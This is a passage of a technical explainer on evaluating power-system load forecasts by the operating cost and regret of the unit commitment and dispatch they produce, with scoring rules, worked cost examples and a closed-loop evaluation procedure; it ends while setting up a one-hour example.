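# Judging power-system forecasts by the cost of the dispatch they lead to

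## How a load forecast feeds dispatch and how its errors are measured

Load forecasting means predicting how much electricity a power system's customers will use at a given time. Grid operators rely on it because they have to decide hours ahead which power plants will run, and a wrong decision costs money or, at worst, leaves customers without power. Forecasters mostly judge their work by statistical error, the gap between predicted and actual demand. An operator can also judge a forecast by the cost of running the system based on it. The two measures often agree, but they can rank two forecasters in opposite order.

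Load is electricity demand at a given time, in megawatts (MW). A plant that runs at 1 MW for an hour produces one megawatt-hour (MWh). Wind and solar farms produce what the weather allows, so operators often work with net load, which is the load left for other plants to cover after subtracting wind and solar output. A net load forecast combines errors in predicting load with errors in predicting wind and solar output. The wind and solar errors can be large. For example, a single wind farm's output is much harder to predict a day ahead than a whole region's demand.

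### One day of operation

According to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's handbook, *2024 Energy Primer*, electricity markets can store only a portion of what customers use, so operators must match supply and demand exactly at every moment and in every location. Demand barely responds to price in the short term, partly because most households pay a preset rate, so power plants must adjust their output instead. This adjustment becomes more expensive as load rises because higher demand requires plants that cost more to run.

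The process starts with a forecast of load or net load for each hour of the next day. The operator uses it to decide which generating units to switch on and when, a decision called unit commitment. FERC explains in *RTO in America* that operators make this decision a day ahead because large plants have to start up well before they produce and their owners may need to arrange fuel. The decision also limits the operator's later choices. A large steam plant burns fuel during startup, before it delivers any electricity. It then usually has to stay on for a minimum number of hours, cannot run below a minimum output, and has to stay off for some time after it shuts down.

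In economic dispatch, the operator sets the output of each available unit to meet load at the lowest total cost. In the simplest case, the operator uses the cheapest unit first and adds more expensive ones until total output equals load. FERC illustrates this with three plants. Plant A can produce up to 600 MW at $50 per MWh, plant B 300 MW at $100, and plant C 150 MW at $150. At a load of 500 MW, only A runs. At 825 MW, A runs at full output and B supplies the other 225 MW. At 975 MW, all three run, with C supplying 75 MW. In practice, the operator must also stay within the limits of transmission lines and the speed at which each unit can change its output.

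Operators keep some of the capacity they have switched on as reserve, ready to raise or lower output at short notice if a plant fails or load differs from the forecast. Reserve costs money even on days when it isn't needed, and FERC describes the operator's aim as committing just enough capacity for reliability.

On the day, operators adjust the plants at short intervals, often every 5 to 15 minutes. This correction of the schedule, made once actual load and renewable output are known, is called redispatch. Operators can still raise or lower the output of running units within their limits, call on reserve, start fast units such as small gas turbines, and curtail wind or solar output when there is too much of it. As a last resort, they can disconnect customers. But it is too late to bring a cold steam plant into service or to recover the fuel used in an unnecessary start.

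Many markets are more complicated than this sequence. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, clears its day-ahead market against the demand buyers bid for, plus some reserves, and settles deviations in its real-time market. Forecasts there enter partly through the buyers' bids, and the cost of an error falls on many parties. Most studies of forecast value instead assume that a single operator schedules all the plants from one forecast and bears the whole cost.

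### What a wrong forecast costs

Over-forecasts and under-forecasts raise costs in different ways. In *Analysis of the value for unit commitment of improved load forecasts*, Hobbs (1999) simulated forecasts with the error patterns experienced by users of a neural-network forecasting system, then ran them through commitment and dispatch models of several power systems. Over-forecasts led to too much committed capacity, raising start-up and fixed costs. Under-forecasts led to purchases of expensive power on the spot market or from peaking plants, which run only when demand is high.

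An under-forecast can also leave too few units online to meet demand. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in their review, *Decision-Focused Learning for Future Power System Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, that the operator then has to shed load. Modellers price each MWh of unserved demand at the value of lost load, which they set far above the running cost of any plant.

FERC's three plants, with some invented details, can show how a load forecast feeds into dispatch. Suppose the schedule covers a single hour and A is always on. B needs a day's notice, costs 2,000 dollars to start and cannot run below 100 MW. C can start within minutes at no extra cost, and the value of lost load is 10,000 dollars per MWh. B stays off if the forecast is 580 MW but is switched on if it is 700 MW.

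| Forecast (MW) | Actual load (MW) | What happens | Operating cost (dollars) | Operating cost under a perfect forecast (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 580 | A runs at 480 MW, B at its minimum of 100 MW | 36,000 | 29,000 |
| 580 | 700 | A runs at 600 MW, C at 100 MW | 45,000 | 42,000 |
| 580 | 800 | A runs at 600 MW, C at 150 MW; 50 MW goes unserved | 552,500 | 52,000 |

Operating cost is the cost of the schedule plus the cost of correcting it, including penalties for unserved load and curtailed renewables. The gap between the last two columns is the forecast's regret, the extra cost compared with a perfect forecast. In the first row, the regret is 7,000 dollars because the operator pays for an unnecessary start, and B, running at its minimum output, displaces 100 MW that A could have produced at half the price. The error in the second row is also 120 MW but in the opposite direction,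 and the regret is 3,000 dollars because C costs more than B would have. The error in the third row is less than twice as large, yet the regret exceeds 500,000 dollars because the operator has run out of plants that can still start.

On average, better forecasts save money. In the systems that Hobbs examined, a 1% reduction in the mean absolute percentage error (the average size of the error relative to load) lowered variable generation costs by roughly 0.1% to 0.3% when that error was between 3% and 5%. For a 10,000 MW utility, the estimated saving was up to $1.6 million a year. These figures date from the 1990s, before wind and solar power supplied much electricity. They also describe an average relation between error and cost, so the more accurate of two particular forecasters may still lead to higher costs.

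### Measures of statistical error

A point forecast gives one number for each hour, such as 700 MW at six in the evening, while a probabilistic forecast gives the distribution of values that load might take. Pohle (2020) observes that point forecasts convey only limited information but are easier to construct, and that they were still the most widely issued. A probabilistic forecast often consists of quantiles, which are levels that load should stay below with a stated probability, or of scenarios, each a possible course of load through the day.

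For point forecasts, write *y* for actual load, *ŷ* for the forecast, *t* for the hour and *N* for the number of hours. The mean squared error (MSE) and its square root (RMSE) are

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_t - y_t)^2, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}$$

The MSE is in squared megawatts, and its square root is in megawatts. Both rank forecasters in the same order. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one error of 40 MW adds as much to the total as four errors of 20 MW. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of weather-forecasting specialists, considers this useful where large errors are especially undesirable, but warns that it may encourage conservative forecasts. The point forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the distribution of possible loads.

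The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) expresses each error as a share of actual load:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\hat{y}_t - y_t}{y_t}\right|$$

Expressing the error as a percentage of load makes it possible to compare power systems of different sizes. It works badly for net load, which can fall close to zero on a windy, sunny day, because a small error in megawatts then becomes a very large percentage.

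These simple measures can disagree. Suppose load is 1,000 MW in each of four hours. One forecaster misses by 20 MW every hour, and another is exact for three hours and misses by 40 MW in the fourth. Both have an RMSE of 20 MW, but the first has a MAPE of 2% and the second 1%. Neither measure shows whether a forecast was too high, in which case the operator pays for idle plants, or too low, in which case it pays for emergency power.

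Pinball loss does depend on the direction. It scores a forecast *q* of the quantile at level *τ*, meaning the value that load should stay below with probability *τ*:

$$L_\tau(q, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

When *τ* is 0.9, a load 100 MW above the forecast gives a loss of 90, and a load 100 MW below it gives a loss of 10. The forecast with the lowest average loss is therefore the level that load exceeds one time in ten. When *τ* is 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error in either direction.

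The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) scores the whole forecast distribution. For every possible level of load, it compares the forecast probability that load would be at or below that level with the outcome, which counts as 1 if actual load was at or below the level and 0 if it was above. The score is the sum of the squared differences over all levels. It is in megawatts, and lower is better. For a point forecast, it equals the absolute error. It also equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels.

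The CRPS scores each hour separately, but unit commitment depends on how load changes from hour to hour. A steep evening rise may require a plant that would not be needed if the same hourly loads came in a different order. The energy score extends the CRPS to all the hours together. It is the average distance between the forecaster's scenarios and the actual load over those hours, minus half the average distance between pairs of scenarios. Scenarios must differ from one another to reflect uncertainty, but without the subtraction a forecaster would score best by clustering them around a single guess.

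### Quality and value

These formulas measure what the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, called quality: the correspondence between forecasts and observations. They include no power plants, fuel prices or start-up times, so they do not measure what he called value, the economic or other benefit that decision makers get from using the forecasts. His third kind of goodness, consistency, is the correspondence between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement, and it matters when someone considers shading a forecast on purpose. Murphy wrote that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" (quoted in Palmer and Richardson, 2014, *Decisions, decisions…!*); they acquire it by influencing what users decide.

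In weather forecasting, accuracy and usefulness don't always go together. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research describes a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. It would score poorly on most standard measures but could be very useful to a forecaster issuing a public forecast. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is accurate but nearly worthless. The group also considers fog at airports, where missing an event is so costly that deliberate over-forecasting may be justified, even though scores based on squared error penalise it heavily.

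Lipiecki, Maciejowska and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, studied a battery that uses a price forecast to choose one hour of the day to charge and a later one to discharge. Two forecasts with the same RMSE of 10 yielded profits of 24.68 and 0.16. The battery's owner needs to know which hours will be cheapest and most expensive, and an average error over all 24 hours gives little information about that. Across 192 forecasts of German prices, the rank correlation between RMSE and profit was only −0.169. It was −0.964 for a measure of how far actual prices in the chosen hours lay from the day's true extremes, which is less surprising than it looks because that measure is close to the lost profit itself. The experiment used price forecasts, and a battery's decision is much simpler than unit commitment, so the size of these differences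 does not carry over to load forecasts.

Most load forecasting models still come from accuracy-based training, which fits them to minimise a statistical error such as the MSE. Li and colleagues explain that this approach assumes a lower error leads to better decisions. Decision-focused training instead fits the model to minimise the cost of the decisions made from its forecasts. An operator who tries one forecaster of each kind may find that the accuracy-trained one has the lower RMSE but the decision-focused one has the lower operating cost, and must then choose between them.

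## Why a forecast with lower squared error can cost more

Squared error and operating cost rank forecasts in the same order if the extra cost of an error is proportional to its square, with the same constant for over- and under-forecasts and in every hour. Real power systems depart from these conditions in several ways, so a forecast with lower squared error can lead to higher operating cost. Sometimes the operator can eliminate this extra cost by adding a fixed number of megawatts to every forecast. In other cases, the forecast that leads to lower cost contains more information useful for dispatch, and no fixed correction to the other forecast can make up for that.

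### When the two rankings agree

Suppose slow plants follow a day-ahead schedule and fast plants cover whatever load remains on the day. In each group, the cost of one more MWh rises in a straight line with output, with slope *a* for the slow plants and *b* for the fast ones, and no plant reaches its limits. For every load there is then a cheapest split between the two groups. A wrong forecast moves the plants away from that split, and the regret for the hour is

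$$\text{regret} = \frac{k}{2}(\hat{y}-y)^2, \qquad k = \frac{b^2}{a+b}$$

The first misplaced megawatts cost almost nothing, because both groups produce at nearly the same price near the cheapest split. The price gap widens with each further megawatt, so doubling the error quadruples the regret. If both slopes are 0.10 dollars per MWh for each extra megawatt, *k* is 0.05. An error of 100 MW then costs 250 dollars, and an error of 200 MW costs 1,000 dollars.

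The average regret over many hours is *k*/2 times the mean squared error (MSE). Since *k* is the same for every forecaster, the forecasts with the lower MSE always lead to the lower dispatch cost. The best number to schedule from is the mean of the possible loads.

Savage proved in 1971 that, up to a constant factor, squared error is the only score that depends on the error alone and always rewards forecasting the mean (cited in Gneiting, 2009, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*). If an operator's cost depends only on the error but is not quadratic, the mean will not in general be the cheapest schedule.

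### When shortfalls cost more than surpluses

Squared error penalizes over-forecasts and under-forecasts of the same size equally, but they rarely cost operators the same amount. In an example from Li and colleagues, a forecast 3% too low costs more than one 5% too high, because the low forecast forces the operator to shed load. Emergency power often costs more than $1,000 per MWh (Hong and Lee, 2026, *Reliable Grid Forecasting*).

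In the simplest model of this asymmetry, each MWh of shortfall costs *c<sub>u</sub>* and each MWh of surplus costs *c<sub>o</sub>*. The operator schedules *s* megawatts, and load *Y* has the cumulative distribution *F*, so that *F*(*s*) is the probability that load is at or below *s*. The expected cost is

$$C(s) = c_u\,\mathbb{E}[\max(Y-s,0)] + c_o\,\mathbb{E}[\max(s-Y,0)]$$

Now raise the schedule by one megawatt. With probability 1 − *F*(*s*), load is above the schedule and the extra megawatt saves *c<sub>u</sub>*. With probability *F*(*s*), it is surplus and costs *c<sub>o</sub>*. Raising the schedule pays until the expected saving equals the expected cost:

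$$c_u\,(1-F(s^*)) = c_o\,F(s^*) \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(s^*) = \frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}$$

The cheapest schedule is therefore a quantile of load. Economists call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must choose how many papers to buy before knowing how many customers will come.

If *c<sub>u</sub>* = 50 and *c<sub>o</sub>* = 5 dollars, the best schedule is the 50/55 (about 0.909) quantile of load, a level that load exceeds in one hour out of eleven. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 MW, that quantile is about 133 MW above the mean. Forecast A is unbiased, while forecast B has the same standard deviation but is 150 MW too high on average.

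| Schedule | RMSE (MW) | Average shortfall (MW) | Average surplus (MW) | Expected cost (dollars per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 100 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 2,194 |
| Forecast B | 180 | 2.9 | 152.9 | 911 |
| Forecast A plus 133 MW | 166 | 4.3 | 137.3 | 900 |

B's RMSE is 80% higher than A's, but dispatch based on B costs less than half as much. B could be A with 150 MW added, so it contains no better information about load. An operator who has A can get a slightly lower cost than B's by adding 133 MW. RMSE misranked the two forecasts because the operator scheduled from a mean when minimizing expected cost required a quantile.

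For normal errors with standard deviation *σ*, the cost after the best shift is (*c<sub>u</sub>* + *c<sub>o</sub>*)*σφ*(*z*), where *z* is the shift in standard deviations and *φ* is the normal density. At these prices, that is about 9 dollars an hour per megawatt of *σ*. Once every forecast has its best shift, cost is proportional to *σ*, which equals the RMSE for an unbiased forecast. An operator who compares forecasts without shifting them first could pick the wrong forecaster. Suppose a second forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 120 MW, and it already adds 160 MW to its forecasts. Its RMSE is 200 MW and it costs 1,080 dollars an hour, which is half the cost of A as issued but a fifth more than the cost of A after its best shift.

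The same calculation applies to renewable output, but in the opposite direction, because promising too much solar power creates a shortfall. *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) makes over-commitment three times as expensive as under-commitment, so the best commitment is the 25% quantile. At those prices, a model with a higher RMSE had the lower penalty. Manoharan (2026), in *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios*, sets the penalties at 80 for shortage and 5 for surplus and also arrives at a low quantile of renewable output. Both results mean scheduling for more net load than expected.

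Scheduling high is not always right, though. *Prescribing net demand for two-stage electricity generation scheduling* (Morales, Muñoz and Pineda, 2021) gives an example with a small, inflexible generator and a larger, flexible one. The small unit supplies up to 60 MW at 5 euros per MWh, but turning it down at short notice costs another 20 euros per MWh. The larger unit costs 15 euros per MWh when scheduled ahead and 20 at short notice, and turning it down saves 10.

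When load is well below 60 MW, a surplus MWh costs 5 euros to schedule and 20 to cancel, or 25 in total. A missing MWh costs 15, because the larger unit replaces it at 20 euros instead of 5. The best schedule is therefore the 0.375 quantile (15/40), which is below the median. When load is well above 60 MW, an error costs 5 euros per MWh in either direction, so the median is best. Morales and colleagues fitted one linear correction to all loads. It multiplied the forecast by 0.982, subtracted about 0.3 MW and reduced cost by 0.40%. When they cut the larger unit's short-notice price to 15 euros, the multiplier fell to 0.899 and the saving rose to 3.10%.

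Even a perfect forecast may not lead to the cheapest dispatch. Li and colleagues describe a system whose rules require the operator to buy a certain amount of reserve in advance. A forecast 3% too low then leads to a lower cost than a perfect one, and so has negative regret, because the operator covers the gap with reserve it has already paid for. This saving reduces the safety margin, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so a comparison that puts no price on reliability would overstate the saving.

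### Separating the shift from the information

Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, split a forecast's average score into parts that show how much a shift would help:

$$\text{score} = \text{MCB}_u + \text{MCB}_c - \text{DSC} + \text{UNC}$$

MCB<sub>u</sub> is the part that can be removed by shifting every forecast by the best constant. MCB<sub>c</sub> is the further improvement from recalibrating, which means replacing each forecast value with the number that would have scored best on the past occasions when that value was forecast. DSC, for discrimination, is how much the recalibrated forecast improves on the best fixed number, so it measures how well the forecast separates high loads from low ones. UNC is the score of that fixed number and is the same for all forecasters.

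The split works for squared error when the target is the mean and for pinball loss when it is a quantile. The cost in the example is 55 times the pinball loss at level 0.909, so the split also works in dollars. The best shift removes 1,294 of A's 2,194 dollars and 11 of B's 911, leaving 900 for each. Under squared error, the shift accounts for none of A's score and for 22,500 of B's 32,500 squared megawatts. The forecasts carry equal information under both scores, which differ only in the level at which each forecast should be set.

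Gneiting and Resin prove that if the errors are independent of the forecast, a constant shift does everything recalibration can. If errors are larger when the forecast is high, a constant shift of 133 MW will be too small on a hot afternoon and too large at night, so the operator needs a correction that grows with the forecast.

*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) develops tests, based on a straight-line recalibration, of whether two forecasts differ in calibration or in discrimination. In its stock-market example, the volatility model with the better score failed a standard calibration test. A simpler model passed the test but scored worse because it discriminated less well. A buyer of load forecasts would usually prefer poor calibration to poor discrimination, since the buyer can correct poor calibration using past data alone.

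Hong and Lee trained neural networks to forecast load in California, using data from November 2023 to November 2025. They found that training on several quantiles at once reduced large under-forecasts, but in a severe case it also raised the average bias from 109 to 1,862 MW. They call the result "fake safety". That is a fair description of the model, which had not learned to predict load better. But if shortfalls are expensive enough, some of that inflation saves money, until the forecast passes the best quantile and each further megawatt costs more than it saves.

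### Errors that a constant shift cannot repair

The cost of an error also depends on when it occurs. In the evening, load may climb as solar output falls, and the running units may already be raising output as fast as they can. Only expensive fast units can then cover a shortfall. At three in the morning, the same shortfall may cost very little. The size of the error matters too. In another example from Li and colleagues, raising the error from 2.5% to 5% adds much more cost than raising it from zero to 2.5%, because cheap units can absorb only the first part of the error. Costs can also jump when an error changes which units are switched on.

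To see how this affects a constant shift, suppose a shortfall costs $50 per MWh in four evening hours and $5 in the other twenty, while a surplus always costs $5 per MWh. Errors again have a standard deviation of 100 MW.

| Correction to an unbiased forecast | Cost of 20 ordinary hours (dollars) | Cost of 4 scarce hours (dollars) | Total for the day (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 8,800 | 16,800 |
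| 133 MW in every hour | 14,200 | 3,600 | 17,800 |
| 57 MW in every hour, the best constant shift | 9,200 | 5,100 | 14,300 |
| 133 MW in the scarce hours only | 8,000 | 3,600 | 11,600 |

The shift that was right for the scarce hours raises the day's cost if the operator applies it to every hour. The best constant shift achieves about half of the possible saving. California's grid operator already makes selective corrections like this. According to Morales and colleagues, its staff can adjust load forecasts by hand so that the market commits more units and has more ramping capacity.

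Varying the shift by hour does not make up for a forecaster's lack of information about scarce hours. Suppose forecaster D's errors have a standard deviation of 80 MW in ordinary hours and 140 MW in scarce ones, while forecaster E's have 100 MW and 60 MW. D has the lower RMSE over the day, 93 MW against 95. With the best shift in each hour, however, D costs about 11,400 dollars a day and E about 10,100. E is more accurate in scarce hours, but these get little weight in a daily average of squared errors because they are only a sixth of the day. Hong and Lee similarly found that models with comparable MAPE needed materially different amounts of reserve to cover 99.5% of under-forecast errors.

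The location of an error also affects its cost. If the lines into a city are full, only plants inside the city can cover a shortfall there, and they may be expensive. Suppose a shortfall costs 60 dollars per MWh in the city and 5 elsewhere. A forecast that is 30 MW too low in the city and 10 MW too low elsewhere costs 1,850 dollars an hour. One that is 10 MW too low in the city and 40 MW too low elsewhere costs 800 dollars an hour, even though its total error and squared error are both larger. The error in a forecast of the region's total load doesn't show how much of the shortfall is in the city.

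Some details of the geography may not be worth modelling, however. Manoharan tested the value of representing how renewable forecast errors in different zones move together. He compared scenarios that kept the historical links between zones with scenarios that scrambled them but left each zone's own forecast unchanged. Keeping the links saved at most 0.64% of cost, a figure reached only when he inflated the errors eightfold. On the larger of his two grids, which covered nine European countries, lines were at their limits in about two thirds of the hours, so a lack of congestion does not explain the small effect. The model scheduled each hour separately and had no ramp limits. The size of each zone's errors was also the same in both sets of scenarios, so the result does not contradict the city example.

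Errors that persist from hour to hour matter wherever a system carries a stock from one hour to the next, such as energy in a battery or water in a reservoir. Suppose a battery holds 100 MWh and the forecast is 50 MW too low for four hours. The battery covers the first two hours, and emergency plants have to produce the remaining 100 MWh. If the forecast is instead 50 MW too low and 50 MW too high in alternate hours, the battery discharges and then recharges, and no emergency plant runs if losses are ignored. The RMSE is 50 MW in both cases. Adding a constant to the forecast doesn't fix the problem if the forecast is persistently low on some days and persistently high on others.

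Alternating errors are worse for ramping. If a forecast is off by 50 MW in the same direction all evening, it still gets the rise in load right, but if it switches each hour between 50 MW too high and 50 MW too low, it misstates every hourly change by 100 MW. Similarly, the two price forecasts that Lipiecki and colleagues compared had equal RMSE and equal mean absolute error, but the profitable one followed the shape of prices over the day much more closely.

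The harm from persistent errors also depends on how far ahead the schedule relies on the forecast. *Lost Opportunity Costs Under Ramp Stress* (2026) measures the profit that generators forgo by following the dispatch, and compares a method that plans over the next 13 intervals with one that uses current net load and a ten-minute forecast. The 13-interval method had the lower median forgone profit when persistent simulated errors were 1%, but the higher when they were 3%. The result comes from a single stylised error process in a model without a network.

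The effect can become very large over several years. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (2026) examines Brazil, where over-optimistic forecasts of river inflow lead the operator to use too much water early on, so it must later burn expensive fuel or shed load. Across 2,000 simulations, the average operating cost over five years with these forecasts was about seven times that under an alternative policy. Because the forecasts are consistently too high, correcting them would help, but scoring each month separately would miss most of the cost.

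### What each scoring rule rewards

A scoring rule is consistent for a property of a distribution, such as its mean, if a forecaster who reports that property gets the best expected score. In symbols, *S* is consistent for the property *T* if

$$\mathbb{E}_F[S(T(F),Y)] \le \mathbb{E}_F[S(x,Y)]$$

for every distribution *F* under consideration and every other forecast *x*. Squared error is consistent for the mean, absolute error for the median and pinball loss for a quantile. Gneiting argues that whoever requests a point forecast should either name the property in advance or disclose the scoring rule. Otherwise forecasters may answer different questions, and their scores will not be comparable.

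He illustrates the danger with simulated prices of a volatile asset. A statistician who knows how the prices arise forecasts their true mean each day, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist's absolute percentage error is about one-eighteenth of the statistician's. Percentage error favours low forecasts because it gives most weight to low outcomes. The effect is smaller for load, which varies far less than these prices, but a forecaster trained to minimise MAPE still tends to forecast too low, which is usually the more expensive error.

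Weighting the errors can also change which forecast scores best. An evaluator who cares about peaks might multiply each squared error by a weight *w*(*Y*) that depends on the actual load *Y*. Gneiting shows that the best forecast is then the mean of a reweighted distribution, E[*Yw*(*Y*)]/E[*w*(*Y*)]. If load is equally likely to be 900 or 1,100 MW and errors at 1,100 MW count three times as much, the best forecast moves from 1,000 to 1,050 MW. A weight that depends only on the hour of the day doesn't change the best forecast, because it is the same for every load that might occur in that hour.

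### When one forecast beats another under every rule

Squared error is only one of many rules consistent for the mean. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, showed that all of them are weighted sums of very simple scores, one for each threshold *θ*:

$$S_\theta(x,y) = \begin{cases} |y-\theta| & \text{if } \theta \text{ lies between } x \text{ and } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

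Each of these elementary scores is the regret from a yes-or-no decision that pays off only if the outcome exceeds *θ*. Starting a power plant can be such a decision. With the costs assumed earlier for FERC's three plants, starting plant B pays off when load exceeds 670 MW. For loads between 600 and 700 MW, a wrong decision costs $100 for each megawatt between the actual load and 670 MW. Forecasts of 610 and 660 MW lead to the same decision and cost, even though their squared errors differ.

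Adding up the elementary scores over all thresholds with equal weight gives half the squared error. The MSE therefore gives equally large errors around 300 MW and 670 MW the same penalty, although the operator may have no decision to make around 300 MW. Two scoring rules that weight the thresholds differently can rank forecasters differently, even when forecasting the mean gives the best expected score under both.

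One forecast dominates another if its expected score is at least as good under every scoring rule consistent for the chosen property, so the choice among those rules cannot reverse the ranking. Ehm and colleagues check for dominance with a Murphy diagram, which plots each forecast's average elementary score against the threshold. If one forecast's curve is never above the other's, that forecast dominates in the sample. If scarce hours are also the hours of highest load, the curves for D and E would cross, with D better at low thresholds and E better at high ones.

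A forecaster who makes ideal use of some information dominates anyone who uses only part of it. Krüger and Ziegel (2018), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, extended this to forecasters with different sources of information. Among forecasts that are right on average whenever they take a given value, one dominates another exactly when its values are more spread out, meaning that every convex function of the forecast has at least as high an expected value. Suppose load departs from normal because of four independent influences of equal size. A forecaster who knows two of them dominates one who knows only one of the others, although neither has the other's information. The wider spread helps here because it reflects knowledge. Adding random noise also spreads forecasts out, but they are then no longer right on average at each value. Krüger and Ziegel also found cases in which one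 biased or noisy forecast dominates another.

One forecast dominates another only for a particular property of the load, such as its mean or a quantile. If B is A plus 150 MW, A dominates B as a forecast of mean load, so no scoring rule consistent for the mean can rank B ahead of A. But an operator who schedules directly from the forecasts pays 2,194 dollars an hour with A and 911 with B. If A is shifted to the 0.909 quantile, it dominates B as a forecast of that quantile.

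## How to score a forecast by dispatch cost, step by step

The cost calculations so far mostly used fixed prices for each MWh of shortfall or surplus. In a real power system those prices depend on which plants are running, so an evaluator has to simulate the schedule each forecast leads to and the correction that follows, which is called closed-loop evaluation. *Application-Driven Learning* (Dias Garcia, Street and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the closed loop with common practice among grid operators, where the results of dispatch never feed back into the forecasting.

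The procedure has six steps:

1. Solve the day-ahead problem with the forecast, using the operator's own scheduling rules.
2. Fix every decision that the operator could not change later, such as whether a steam plant runs.
3. Solve the redispatch problem with actual load and renewable output.
4. Add the costs of the schedule and the correction to get the operating cost.
5. Run steps 1 to 4 again with actual values in place of the forecast, and subtract that cost to get the regret.
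6. Repeat for every day of a held-out period, meaning one that nobody used to fit or tune the forecasts.

Only the forecast may differ between runs. If the plants, prices or scheduling rules also change, the evaluator can't tell what caused a difference in cost.

### The two problems

Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth (2025), in *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment*, give a full version of both problems. The shorter version here leaves out the network. For unit *g* in hour *t*, *u* is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, *v* is 1 if it starts, and *p* is its output. The forecast net load is *ŷ*, the load that the plan leaves unserved is *ℓ*, and the renewable output that it curtails is *w*. The day-ahead problem is

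$$\min \sum_t \Big[\sum_g \big(S_g v_{g,t} + c_g p_{g,t}\big) + V\ell_t + K w_t\Big]$$

$$\begin{aligned}
&\textstyle\sum_g p_{g,t} + \ell_t = \hat{y}_t + w_t && \text{(balance)}\\
&\underline{P}_g u_{g,t} \le p_{g,t} \le \overline{P}_g u_{g,t} && \text{(output limits)}\\
&p_{g,t} - p_{g,t-1} \le R_g u_{g,t-1} + R^{s}_g (1-u_{g,t-1}) && \text{(ramping up)}\\
&p_{g,t-1} - p_{g,t} \le R_g u_{g,t} + R^{s}_g (1-u_{g,t}) && \text{(ramping down)}\\
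&v_{g,t} \ge u_{g,t} - u_{g,t-1} && \text{(starts)}\\
&\textstyle\sum_{s=t-U_g+1}^{t} v_{g,s} \le u_{g,t} && \text{(minimum time on)}\\
&\textstyle\sum_{s=t-D_g+1}^{t} v_{g,s} \le 1-u_{g,t-D_g} && \text{(minimum time off)}
\end{aligned}$$

The objective adds start-up costs *S*, running costs *c*, unserved load at the value of lost load *V*, and curtailment at a penalty *K*. The balance sets output plus unserved load equal to forecast net load plus curtailed output. Curtailed output is added to net load because curtailing wind leaves more load for the other plants. The output limits keep a running unit between its minimum and maximum, and a unit that is off at zero. A running unit can change its output by at most *R* from one hour to the next, or by at most *R<sup>s</sup>* in the hour it starts or stops. The next constraint records a start whenever a unit goes from off to on, so that the objective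 includes its start-up cost. A unit that started within the last *U* hours must still be on, and a unit that was on *D* hours ago cannot have started since. Unserved load must be between zero and the load, and curtailment between zero and the renewable output.

Redispatch starts from the planned output *p\** and commitment *u\**. It raises output by *r*<sup>+</sup> or lowers it by *r*<sup>−</sup> to meet the actual net load *y*:

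$$\min \sum_t \Big[\sum_g \big(c^{+}_g r^{+}_{g,t} - c^{-}_g r^{-}_{g,t}\big) + V\ell_t + K w_t\Big]$$

$$\begin{aligned}
&q_{g,t} = p^{*}_{g,t} + r^{+}_{g,t} - r^{-}_{g,t} && \text{(corrected output)}\\
&\textstyle\sum_g q_{g,t} + \ell_t = y_t + w_t && \text{(balance)}\\
&\underline{P}_g u_{g,t} \le q_{g,t} \le \overline{P}_g u_{g,t} && \text{(output limits)}\\
&0 \le r^{+}_{g,t} \le R^{+}_g,\quad 0 \le r^{-}_{g,t} \le R^{-}_g && \text{(size of the correction)}\\
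&u_{g,t} = u^{*}_{g,t} \text{ for slow units} && \text{(fixed commitment)}
\end{aligned}$$

The ramp limits now apply to *q*. An extra MWh at short notice costs *c*<sup>+</sup>, and a cancelled MWh saves *c*<sup>−</sup>. The last constraint implements step 2.

The operating cost *J*(*ŷ*, *y*) is the start-up cost of every unit that actually started, plus the running cost of the planned output, plus the redispatch objective. The day-ahead penalties stay out of the sum, because the operator may still be able to serve load that the plan left unserved. Regret is then

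$$\text{regret} = J(\hat{y}, y) - J(y, y)$$

*Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting* (Zhang, Wang and Hug, 2021) uses this definition and also expresses regret as a percentage of the perfect-forecast cost. When two forecasters face the same days, ranking them by regret or by operating cost gives the same order, because the perfect-forecast cost is the same for both. Regret helps in judging the size of a saving. In a model of the European grid, Morales and colleagues found an average cost of 5,092.8 thousand euros with the operators' forecasts and 3,380.9 thousand with a perfect forecast. Their best correction saved 241.7 thousand, which is 4.7% of the cost but 14% of the regret.

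A perfect forecast gives the lowest possible cost only if it is perfect in every uncertain input. *Probabilistic Dynamic Line Rating with Line Graph Convolutional LSTM* (2025) examines forecasts of how much power lines can carry in the coming day's weather. With an ordinary load forecast, perfect knowledge of the line limits led to higher redispatch costs than cautious probabilistic forecasts of them, because the cautious forecasts left room to absorb errors in load. The day-ahead problem must also include the limits that apply on the day. If it omits the limit on a congested line, even a perfect load forecast will lead to a schedule in which the operator has to turn some plants down, and some imperfect forecasts will have negative regret.

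### A one-hour example

Suppose a system has three plants. The base plant supplies up to 600 MW at $20 per MWh. The slow plant runs between 100 and 300 MW at $35, costs $3,000 to start, and needs a day's notice. The fast plant supplies up to 200 MW at $150 and can start at once. Each plant can raise or lower its output on the day at its ordinary running cost. Actual load is 700 MW.

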